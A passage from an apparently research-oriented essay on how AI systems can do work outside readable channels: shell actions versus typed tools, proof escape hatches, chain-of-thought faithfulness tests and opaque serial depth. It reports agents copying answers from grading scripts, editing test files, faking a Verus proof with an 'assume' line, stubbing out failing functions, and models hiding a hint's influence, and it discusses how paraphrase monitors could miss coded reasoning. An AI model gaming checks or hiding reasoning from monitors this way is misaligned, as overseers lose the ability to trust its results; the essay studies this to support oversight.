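| Third concept has its own labelled value | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Third concept unlabelled, one spare value | 0.68 | 0.69 |
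| Third concept unlabelled, no spare value | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The labelled values carried more hidden information when the model had no spare value to put it in, which is consistent with work moving into the labelled steps. But the effect was modest and the problem was a toy one. Mahinpei and colleagues were testing whether a spare value prevents leakage, and it did not. The spare value's own AUC for the third concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, which they take as a sign that it didn't consistently represent that concept. However, an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the scale reversed, so the spare value may have represented the concept in more runs than the average suggests.

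Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite when they removed a real escape hatch. One version of their passage-reading network had a module called "extract-answer", which skipped the program and picked an answer straight from the text. Without it, the named modules became more faithful, going from 9.5 to 6.9 on a measure where lower is better, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8. Subramanian and colleagues explain that the named modules got no training on a question when the network used "extract-answer", so removing it gave them more training on their own tasks.

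Removing readable steps may be riskier. If a program for finding the longest touchdown has no sorting step, its "find touchdowns" step has to pick out the longest one itself. Subramanian and colleagues report that faithfulness worsened to 8.4 when they removed the sorting and comparison modules. Their scores were 6.5 with module supervision and 11.2 without it (lower is better), so whether the removal hurt faithfulness, and by how much, depends on which model is the right comparison.

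None of these experiments narrows a side channel in steps while measuring leakage into the named concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues scrambled concepts and channels separately, but they couldn't have detected information moving from the channel into the concepts because their training method deliberately prevented leakage there. The two closest results differ, probably because the labelled steps could handle more of the task in one case than in the other. Mahinpei and colleagues' model had no legitimate way to represent the third concept, and errors in the answer could reshape its two labelled scores. Subramanian and colleagues' network already had modules for many of the steps it needed, and the hatch had been keeping those modules from learning.

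## Agents that can act in free-form code or text

A typed action does what its name describes because ordinary software carries it out, whereas a learned module named "find" may not find anything. Every call to refund(order, amount) runs the same refund code. An agent has an escape hatch if it can also run code that it has just written.

A scaffold is the program around a model. It gives the model a list of actions with descriptions, and the model replies with the name of an action and its input values. In the workflow that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes, the model takes those values from the user's request. The scaffold runs the action, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the model gives a final answer.

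A free-form action has one slot that accepts almost anything. The slot may hold a script, a request to another model, or a command for a shell such as Bash, which can run any program on the computer.

### One refund, logged two ways

Suppose an online shop's agent has to refund one broken mug from an order of two. With typed actions, the log has two entries: get_order(4471), which returned two mugs at $18 each, and refund(4471, 18), which returned a confirmation. With a shell, the log may have only one entry, a 30-line script that reads the order from a database, calculates the amount and sends it to the payment service.

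| What a reviewer wants to know | Typed log | Script log |
|---|---|---|
| How much went back, and on which order? | read the two slots | trace the variables, or hope the script printed them |
| Was it under the shop's $50 limit? | compare one number, even before the action runs | find the line that sets the amount |
| Could anything else have changed? | only what the refund code can change | anything the agent's account can reach |
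| How many refunds were there last month? | count the entries named "refund" | work out which scripts issued refunds |

The script is readable, and one advantage is that a line such as `amount = price * broken_items` shows how the $18 was calculated. In the typed version, the model did the calculation itself and logged only the result.

A script has no fixed meaning for the reviewer to rely on, because its effect depends on all its lines and on the files and programs present when it runs. The refund code also no longer limits what the action can do. Records are no longer comparable, because scripts that do the same thing may share no lines, and changing one character can greatly alter what a script does. A free-text request to another model, such as "please sort out the broken mug", is harder still to review, because even a careful reader can't tell from the words what the other model will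 do.

The loss of a bound matters in practice. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) describe developing a test of office tasks. They saw agents with a shell copy answers out of the public grading scripts, and others read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble when training coding agents. Before they added defences, agents read a project's version history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and edited its test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%.

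### Why agents got a shell

Developers usually let agents act in code because it works better. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 17 language models 82 tasks that required several tools. Each model acted either in Python or in one of two fixed formats, JSON (a standard notation for structured data) and formatted text. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With Python it also needed fewer rounds, an average of 5.5 compared with 7.7 for text and 7.6 for JSON, because one script can pass a result from tool to tool or repeat a step for every item in a list. Python was best or joint best for 12 of the 17 models, but none of the open-source models of the time solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

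Token savings are another reason to let agents write code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites reports from Anthropic and Cloudflare that models use far fewer tokens when they write code that calls external tools instead of calling the tools directly.

Mak and colleagues ran the most useful recent comparison, since it separates a shell's ability to combine steps in a program from its ability to take actions outside a predefined set. In one condition, the agent wrote programs that could act only through the typed tools. The table gives average percentage scores on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 174 tasks, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law.

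| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs calling typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell alone | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

Combining typed tools in a program helped in only one of the four cases, so most of the shell's advantage probably had other causes. One possible cause is that the shell could access things that the researchers' 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany did not cover. Another is that developers train these models heavily on shell commands. Only 65% of the restricted programs' calls on TheAgentCompany succeeded, against about 92% for the shell. Better typed tools, or models with more training in using them, might therefore close some of the gap.

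Opus 4.8 also cost less with the shell, at $0.37 per task on TheAgentCompany with only the shell and $1.20 with only typed tools. Part of the saving comes from doing more in each call. About 94% of shell calls on TheAgentCompany and 97% on APEX-Agents combined commands or used other program-like constructions, so counting log entries understates how much an agent did through the shell.

When agents had both typed tools and a shell, they still made many typed calls. The median was 13.5 calls per task on TheAgentCompany, about 6 of them to the shell, and 11.5 on APEX-Agents, about 3 of them to the shell. These medians cover slightly different sets of tasks, but they suggest that somewhat under half of calls were opaque on the first benchmark and about a quarter on the second. Keeping the typed tools made no detectable difference to the average score, though it usually increased token use. In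 programming, by contrast, *TraceLab* (2026) found that running commands was the most common action for both Claude and Codex.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with Python scripts that called typed functions. Scripts did as well or better for 11 of 14 models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, kept writing line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their scripts.

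The test of chained calls, in which one call needs the result of the one before, also shows how readable code can hide work. An agent using JSON called the first function, received its result and then made the second call. An agent writing a script made both calls at once, so it worked out the intermediate result itself and wrote it into the script as a plain number. Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.2% of these chains right this way, compared with 80.8% using JSON. A reviewer can read the script but can't see where the number came from. Single-line visual programs that pass the whole question to a general model hide work in much the same way.

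### How training changes the mix of actions

All of those comparisons used finished models. Several groups have instead counted tool calls during reinforcement learning, and the counts move in both directions.

In mathematics, models usually learn to run more code. *ToRL* (2025) reports that the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), the share dipped and then rose, and the models mostly settled on one call per problem. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one.

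Whether free-form actions make a system more opaque depends on what they replace. A short Python calculation is easier to check than arithmetic inside a network, so using code may well be more legible in that case. But this holds only if the code does the calculation. A model can solve the problem in its written reasoning, or in its activations, and then run a script that prints the answer. *ToRL* partly addresses this by separating code written before the final answer from code that only checks it afterwards, and the share written before rose during training. But a script that prints a number the model already had would still count as code written before the answer.

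Tool use can fall during training on image tasks. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that calls to image tools dropped from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, and interprets this as efficiency. That may be correct, but fewer calls also mean that less of the visual work appears in the log and more of it happens in activations. For this kind of system, the drop is evidence for the hypothesis.

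One reason for a drop may be that calls can do harm. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. Training reduced the errors that calls caused more reliably than it increased the number of errors that calls fixed. In one of the models, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the gains and the harm from calls.

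Habits from earlier training also persist. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per sample, while a model first trained with a reward for tool use kept making three to five calls after that reward was removed. *PRIOR* (2026) gave the same further training to three models that had first learned from examples with few, some and many tool calls respectively. They reached about the same accuracy but used tools at very different rates, and examples with more calls did not reliably lead to more lasting tool use. As in the two-path model, the outcome reward left the division of work largely undetermined.

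None of these studies separates typed actions from free-form ones, though Du and colleagues come closest. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in different coding scaffolds, with a reward of 1 if its change to a program passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They then sorted the tool calls in the first and last 420 attempts of two of the runs.

In the OpenHands scaffold, the model shifted towards typed tools. The share of calls that used the shell to inspect files fell from 20.1% to 9.7%, while the share that used the scaffold's own "view" command rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. In the Claude Code scaffold, the shell's share rose slightly, from 6.5% to 7.3%, and the share of structured file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. Both scaffolds used the same model and reward, so the direction of the shift seems to depend on the scaffold. Du and colleagues caution that the categories are only roughly comparable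 because the scaffolds offer different tools.

On the same 120 tasks, the share of the model's output outside tool calls rose from 22% to 39% in OpenHands and from 18% to 39% in Claude Code. So the model wrote more readable text around its actions, though that text may not have determined them.

In a separate run, a different model stopped issuing typed tool calls and wrote its shell commands as ordinary text, which the scaffold did not run. Its average reward fell from 0.35 to 0.05. An outside observer would have seen the share of typed calls collapse, but the model had not switched to another working way of acting.

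No published study appears to measure what share of a deployed agent's actions are opaque over the course of training. Du and colleagues used research runs, categorized only some of the calls, and counted each call equally regardless of how much it did. A developer could fill most of this gap by giving saved versions of a model from different points in training the same tasks in the same scaffold, and classifying every action as opaque or not.

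### Sub-policies that dissolve

An older version of the problem appears in hierarchical reinforcement learning. Researchers wanted agents to plan in larger units, such as "go to the door", rather than in single movements. Each unit, called an option, consists of a policy for choosing movements and a rule for when to stop. In 2017, Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced the option-critic architecture, which learns both parts from the final reward.

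The reward gives the agent no reason to keep the larger units. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only for reward tend to disappear in the long run, because single movements can solve any task optimally. Either each option shrinks to a single step, or one option is used for the whole task. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) also describes degenerate options as the eventual result of the original method.

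Options shrink because of how the agent learns when to stop. Let A be the value of continuing with the current option minus the value of choosing again. Training makes stopping more likely when A is negative and less likely when A is positive. But if the agent always picks the best option when it chooses again, A is zero for the best option and negative for the others. Training can therefore only make stopping more likely, and eventually the agent may choose again at every step.

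The remedy is to penalize switching, so that training depends on the sign of A + η, where η is the penalty, instead of the sign of A. Suppose continuing is worth 9.9 and choosing again is worth 10, so A is −0.1. Training would normally make stopping more likely, but a penalty of 0.2 brings the sum to +0.1 and makes stopping less likely. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), which introduced this penalty, reports that options then lasted longer and did not shrink over time. In a navigation task, the agent mostly switched at intersections, where it had a decision to make. *Attention Option-Critic* describes the size of the penalty as hard to interpret. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), the agent learns a separate penalty for each situation and option.

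Options have no agreed human names, so this is a precedent for losing structure but not legibility. The same reasoning still applies to agents. If a shell can do everything the typed tools can, rewarding only results gives the agent no reason to keep the typed tools in use. Training can't remove them, because a programmer wrote them, but the agent can stop calling them. A penalty on each shell command would serve the same purpose as η.

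### Keywords that suspend a check

Some programming and proof languages have escape hatches that anyone can count. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, the word "sorry" makes the checker accept a proof with a gap. Dafny and Verus check that programs meet a written specification, and "assume" makes them treat a statement as true without proving it. Rust's "unsafe" blocks permit operations such as following a raw memory address, as the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* explains. These escape hatches weaken checking much more than readability.

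*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a model that had to write a function that decides whether every number in a list is below a threshold, and prove it correct. The function was fine, but instead of proving it correct, the model added a line that assumed what it had to show, that every number was below the threshold. The verifier, Verus, accepted the proof, although anyone who reads the line can see the problem.

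Benchmark designers now search for such lines and reject them, as *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) does for all three proof tools. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) reports that weak scripts in an earlier benchmark missed similar violations. *FATE* (2025) lists leftover "sorry" placeholders among the typical errors in model-written Lean. Published figures on how often models try this are hard to find. People do it too. A hand-written proof used as a starting point in *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) contains nine assumptions across 16 functions.

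Closing one escape hatch can leave another open. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) stops its proof-writing agent from adding assumptions but lets it declare a statement false, because some specifications contain errors. An agent could misuse this option to avoid a hard proof, so a second model reviews each such claim. In one case the reviewer rejected the claim, and the first agent then proved the statement.

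The best measurements of how agents treat "sorry", Lean's placeholder for unfinished work, come from Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*. They replayed the histories of nine large Lean projects, gave three agents the state of the project at each point and asked them to "take the next step". Definitions containing "sorry" received 92% of Claude's edits, 80% of Gemini's and 59% of Codex's, compared with 19% of the human mathematicians'. People often leave a "sorry" deliberately, as a plan for later, but the agents treated it as a request for help. This suggests that visible markers attract repair work. However, the study doesn't measure how many gaps the agents add or close, and Claude edited only about a tenth of the marked definitions.

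Counting uses of "unsafe" also makes it easy to set a target for reducing them in Rust code. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), agents edit the code and then run a tool that counts the "unsafe" keywords in each file. In *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo translated small C utilities into Rust. Giving the model retrieved reference material cut the unsafe lines from 114 to 1 in one utility and from 35 to 1 in another.

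The largest public count of escape hatches comes from Bun, a program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 Claude agents at a time translated it from Zig to Rust in 11 days. By July 2026, the Rust version had about 13,000 "unsafe" keywords covering 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, or about 3.5%. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% were a single line, such as a call into a C library. Zig has no equivalent keyword, so the rewrite made risky code easier to find.

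Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, had counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in May and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. The July figure suggests most of them were still there. The audit also lists functions not marked unsafe that callers can still misuse, so the keyword count misses some of the risk.

Agents also found shortcuts that need no keyword. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote unusually long comments justifying their workarounds. This is the clearest reported case of an agent putting its reasoning into comments, but it is only an anecdote. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing both.

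## How a language model can answer without its written reasoning

Researchers have to infer a language model's unwritten reasoning, because they can't count instances of it as they can count "unsafe" blocks in Rust code. They can alter the chain of thought and see how the answer changes, if at all, or calculate how much the model could have computed without it.

### Why the text is only partly a bottleneck

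Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a fixed stack of layers. The numbers at the top determine the next token. Each layer can also use numbers from earlier positions in the text, but only those that lower layers produced. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. Only the token the model has just chosen returns to the bottom of the stack, as its next input.

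Each token a language model writes can carry far less information than the model's internal state. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token carries at most log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each one carries at most 18 bits. The state after its last layer is a list of 1,152 16-bit numbers, or 18,432 bits.

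The written reasoning is a bottleneck when a model has to start a new round of computation on a finished intermediate result, but not between the question and the answer. While writing the answer, the model can still access the question directly, along with the numbers it computed at every earlier position, and use its full stack of layers to process them. For example, a model asked how many pencils are in three boxes of twelve can compute 36 in the single pass that produces the answer, whatever it wrote beforehand.

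### Why long tasks force a model to write

Some tasks need more rounds of computation than the model's stack of layers can provide. The number of rounds depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but only 10 rounds, because each round can add many pairs at once. Tracing a program in which every line depends on the result of the line before may allow no such saving. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that some forms of planning probably can't be shortened this way, although the proof relies on conjectures that are widely believed but unproven.

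*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why written reasoning helps a model. Each written token starts another pass through the model's layers, so a long chain of thought allows serial computation that a single pass doesn't. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict what a trained model can do without its chain.

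The "ceiling" is the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on a task. One pass through a transformer is such a circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes. If a researcher replaces a model's chain of thought with dots, or with anything else that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the procedure becomes one simple step that writes the dots and one pass that reads them and answers. The number of steps is still fixed, so the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

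A related theorem limits how closely a fixed-depth procedure can imitate a model's chains. The total variation distance between the imitated chains and the real ones must be at least as large as the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a model that is always right on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, the distance must be at least 0.98, so no fixed-depth procedure could have written anything close to its chains.

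The theorems do not require the chain of thought to be readable, so a model that reasoned in a private code would satisfy them as well as one that wrote plain English.

For their main experiment, He and colleagues used a task on which a model should do no better than chance without its written reasoning. An icosahedron has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. The model receives a list of these rotations and has to name the single rotation that has the same effect as performing them all in order. A random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers trained to write down the running result after each rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this written chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Other models, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer,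 scored 71% to 80% with their chains and under 2% without them.

The theorem establishes that every transformer has a limit, but not where that limit is. Models trained to do the task without writing out their reasoning could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations. Large language models have dozens of layers, so they may be able to do many serial steps without writing them down on tasks they were trained on, though a long enough task would exceed their limit.

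Trained models also often do much less than their depth allows. On a similar task that a fixed-depth circuit could in principle always get right, models that wrote no reasoning reached only 25% accuracy. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results stayed at chance, although models of the same depth could follow about 30 rotations in one pass.

The tests on large models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of the four-rotation problems with its full chain, while every model scored 3% or less with filler in place of the chain or with no chain. The paper presents these low scores as a return to the ceiling. But a few layers could easily compute four rotations, and the models did just as badly on versions of the task with a ceiling of 100%. The low scores probably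 reflect training that never taught the models to do this task in their activations, rather than a limit imposed by the task itself.

For ordinary mathematics, the limit on what a model can solve without written reasoning is unknown. Four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500 when filler replaced their written reasoning. They still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model kept the most accuracy. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. These models therefore depended on the text for most of their accuracy on hard mathematics, but kept a sizeable part of their accuracy on easier mathematics without it.

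### Four things the text may be doing

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning in more than one way. Suppose a model has to count the business days between two dates. Developers hope it will write down the number of full weeks and leftover days, then use those figures to work out the answer.

Instead, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation.

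The text may also serve only to give the model more room for computation, since each extra token adds a position at which it can compute, and that computation may be unrelated to the words. He and colleagues point out that if the filler is fixed in advance, the model can't feed intermediate results back into its first layer, so filler allows more computation in parallel but not more sequential steps.

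Finally, the words may no longer have their usual meanings. If the model has come to write "river" for 7 and "stone" for 12, the text contains the real calculation, but a reader can't follow it.

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) propose three tests to tell these cases apart. The table shows how they expect each change to affect the model's confidence in its answer.

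| What the text is for | Remove the text | Replace it with unrelated text | Paraphrase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the answer depends on | large drop | large drop | little change |
| Justifying a settled answer | little change | hard to predict | hard to predict |
| Room for computation | large drop | little change | little change |
| Steps in a private code | large drop | large drop | large drop |

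A real chain of thought can mix all four. A model might work out the weeks in plain words, add the leftover days in its activations, and then write a paragraph justifying the total.

### Trying the tests on models with known faults

To check the tests, Liu and colleagues needed models whose faults they already knew. They chose three tasks that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could rarely solve without a chain of thought: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate (18% correct without a chain, 100% with one), calendar calculations (15% and 93%), and finding the largest connected patch in a grid (18% and 92.5%). They then trained versions of another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples of each task.

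One version learned from ordinary, correct reasoning and served as the healthy comparison. The post-hoc version received the answer in its prompt, before it began to reason. Another version learned to write reasoning about a different task and then answer the original question correctly. For example, it wrote date calculations in response to a question about a string of 0s and 1s. The last version wrote its real reasoning but used a fixed codebook to replace the numerals and key words.

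Each test compares p, the probability the model gives its answer after the original chain, with q, the probability after the change. For removal and replacement the score is

(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

and for paraphrasing the sign is reversed. A score near zero means the change hardly mattered.

As training went on, each test detected the fault it was designed to find. The removal test separated the post-hoc model from the healthy one, the replacement test separated the model that wrote about the wrong task, and the paraphrase test separated the model with the codebook. The paper plots these differences but doesn't list their sizes. On the grid task, the paraphrase signal was strongest early in training and then faded, so the authors recommend running several tests at several points instead of relying on one.

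The tests were run in a favourable setting. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's chain, they left the answer in the prompt, so the model was almost certain to repeat it. In the replacement test, they gave the other model the same kind of irrelevant text it had learned to write. A model that developed either behaviour without being trained to would probably be much harder to detect. However, Liu and colleagues found it difficult to train the irrelevant-text and codebook versions without losing accuracy, which is mild evidence that models don't develop these behaviours easily.

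The formula can also give a higher score to a smaller drop in probability. If removing the chain lowers the probability of the answer from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.83. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, the score is only 0.54. This happens because the score depends on the ratio of the logarithms of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a probability near 100% is close to zero. The score can be useful for comparing versions of one model, but it can't serve as an opaque share.

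### What the tests can miss

Truncating a chain of thought partway through seems a natural way to find out when a model has its answer. He et al. did this with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 and also counted how often the truncated chain already contained the answer.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy (%) | Problems with the answer already in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| First 50% | 33.3 | 38.3 |
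| First 75% | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The two columns rise together, so the model was probably copying an answer it could see. Truncation can show when an answer appears in the text, but not when the model settled on it. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can sometimes detect the answer before it is written. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which probes showed that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing.

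Shuffling has a similar weakness, because the order of the sentences in a chain could still have mattered a great deal when the model was writing them. In He and colleagues' tests, putting the sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but the model only had to find the sentence containing the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as removing the chain, even though the answer survived in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts.

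Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a finer version of this test in *Time-for-Accuracy*, deleting steps to see which ones the answer needs. Any such test measures what a model does with altered text, which may differ from what it does normally. A model that can guess an answer without its chain may still rely on the chain when it has one. A drop in accuracy may also come from unfamiliar input, as in the side-channel tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their scores, especially for models trained intensively on one format.

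Paraphrasing is the best of these tests for finding codes hidden in the choice of words, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, list several ways it could fail. A code based on meanings, such as consistently using "good" for "bad", would survive paraphrasing, though they think a model is unlikely to stumble on an elaborate code of this kind. If the paraphraser runs only occasionally, the model can finish a hidden calculation between paraphrases and write the result in plain words. A weak paraphraser may leave a code intact, while a strong one might be a copy of the model under test and cooperate with it. The test can also raise a false alarm, because rewording can remove expressions of doubt that help a model reason, which lowers its accuracy even though it was using no code.

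Text can omit the reason for an answer even when the answer depends on that text. Young gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and examined 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%.

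That last figure is a rough estimate of how often a hint influenced an answer without the model mentioning it. Young searched for keywords, so the search would miss a mention if a model wrote "the person asking seems knowledgeable" instead of "professor". It also counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons. Some models would have chosen the hinted answer by mistake even without the hint, in which case there was no influence to mention.

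### Putting a number on unwritten work

Tests on text can't rule out reasoning that they didn't trigger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead asked how much serial reasoning a model's design allows between readable steps. Counting layers would be the simplest measure, but it's unclear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design.

A network can be treated as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, in which the points that people can read, normally the tokens, are marked. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Parallel operations don't add to the length, so adding eight numbers has a depth of 3. A limit on the circuit's size excludes giant lookup tables, which could otherwise make a very long computation appear shallow.

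Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is generally impractical, so published depths are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest.

Their definition leaves open which points count as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a stricter version in September 2026, which Sheffield and colleagues developed into a paper. Under this version, a point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human material there, such as text or code, and nobody has since added symbols without human meanings or altered the model to treat the symbols as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a point's status, even if it makes the text hard to follow. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins.

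For a standard transformer, their estimate is

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), S is the length of the context in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from long sums, and a sum of n terms takes log₂ n rounds. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations.

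In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double this total, while doubling the width would raise it only to 5,400 and doubling the context only to 5,220.

The formula gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues get by counting the model's operations one by one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a higher figure for the same model, 4,490, mainly because their circuits can't combine operations as freely. Figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

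| How the 60-layer model works | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes ordinary text of any length that fits the context | 5,160 |
| Runs the whole stack four times for each token | 20,640 |
| Takes 1,000 reasoning steps with nothing readable between them | 5,160,000 |

By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

### Models that loop

The second row of the table describes a looped transformer, which sends each token through some or all of its layers several times before choosing the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers prepare the input, the next four repeat, and the last two produce the output. When the middle four run 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model did better on reasoning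 benchmarks when it ran more loops, without writing any more text.

Later models loop through their layers fewer times. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and a version of Ouro that runs 48 layers four times. Looping makes a model effectively deeper without adding parameters, but each extra pass still takes computing time.

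Raschka doesn't think looping contributes much to hidden reasoning. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and a shorter chain may only mean the model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. That seems reasonable for a small number of loops. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same opaque serial depth as running 120 layers once, and nobody regards a 120-layer model as a new kind of system. The argument weakens as the number of loops grows, and it also depends on unwritten work not carrying over from one token's later loops into the next token's earlier ones.

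Memory-saving designs can break that assumption. A transformer's key-value cache stores numbers that the model will reuse when it processes later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Letting loops share storage reduces memory use, and Geiping and colleagues list this among the features their design supports naturally.

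Suppose a model runs four loops per token but has room to store only two sets of numbers. Loop 3 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, and loop 4 overwrites what loop 2 stored. In loop 1 of the next token, the model reads the numbers that loop 3 produced for the previous token. By loop 3, it has added two more loops of work to that result, and it stores the outcome for the token after. Over 1,000 tokens, a calculation could run through about 2,000 loops without appearing in the text, although no token had more than four. If each loop covered the whole 60-layer stack, the calculation would be about 120,000 layers deep.

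Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument and say that depth in such a design would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A limit on loops per token therefore limits the depth of a whole response only if the loops also keep separate storage, and a developer who reports a depth would have to say whether it describes one token or the whole response. Sharing storage may not be attractive in practice. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried it and halved the cache, but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate storage.

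### Models that feed their activations back

Latent-reasoning models are designed to send information from the top layer directly back to the bottom. During reasoning, COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, feeds the whole top-layer state back in as the next input instead of a token. The last row of the table is for a thousand such steps.

The design by Wang and colleagues keeps the token and feeds the state back alongside it, so the model still writes ordinary text. They trained billion-parameter versions on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. Raschka notes that the shortening disappeared after the models were trained to follow instructions, and that the experiment doesn't show whether shorter reasoning was less faithful. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) also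 passes along the outputs of individual parts of each layer, so that early layers can use what deeper layers computed for the previous token.

Wang and colleagues say that their feedback adds no depth in the long run. This seems to contradict the table, but both are correct because they measure different things. With or without feedback, 1,000 tokens take 1,000 consecutive passes through the stack. In an ordinary transformer, any calculation that spans all those passes has to go through the tokens. With feedback, it can go through the activations alone, and the text may have little relation to it. This is a side channel like the one in the bird classifier, except that it is available again at every token.

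Its designers worried about the opposite kind of bypass, in which a model that had already learned to work from tokens would ignore the fed-back state. They therefore combined the two in a way that makes the state hard to ignore. In a small experiment with a combination that treated the two more equally, they saw no sign that the model ignored the state. That fits the idea that a model will use a wide opaque path if it has one, but the models were small and the experiment didn't measure how much of the reasoning moved to that path.

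### What depth can't show

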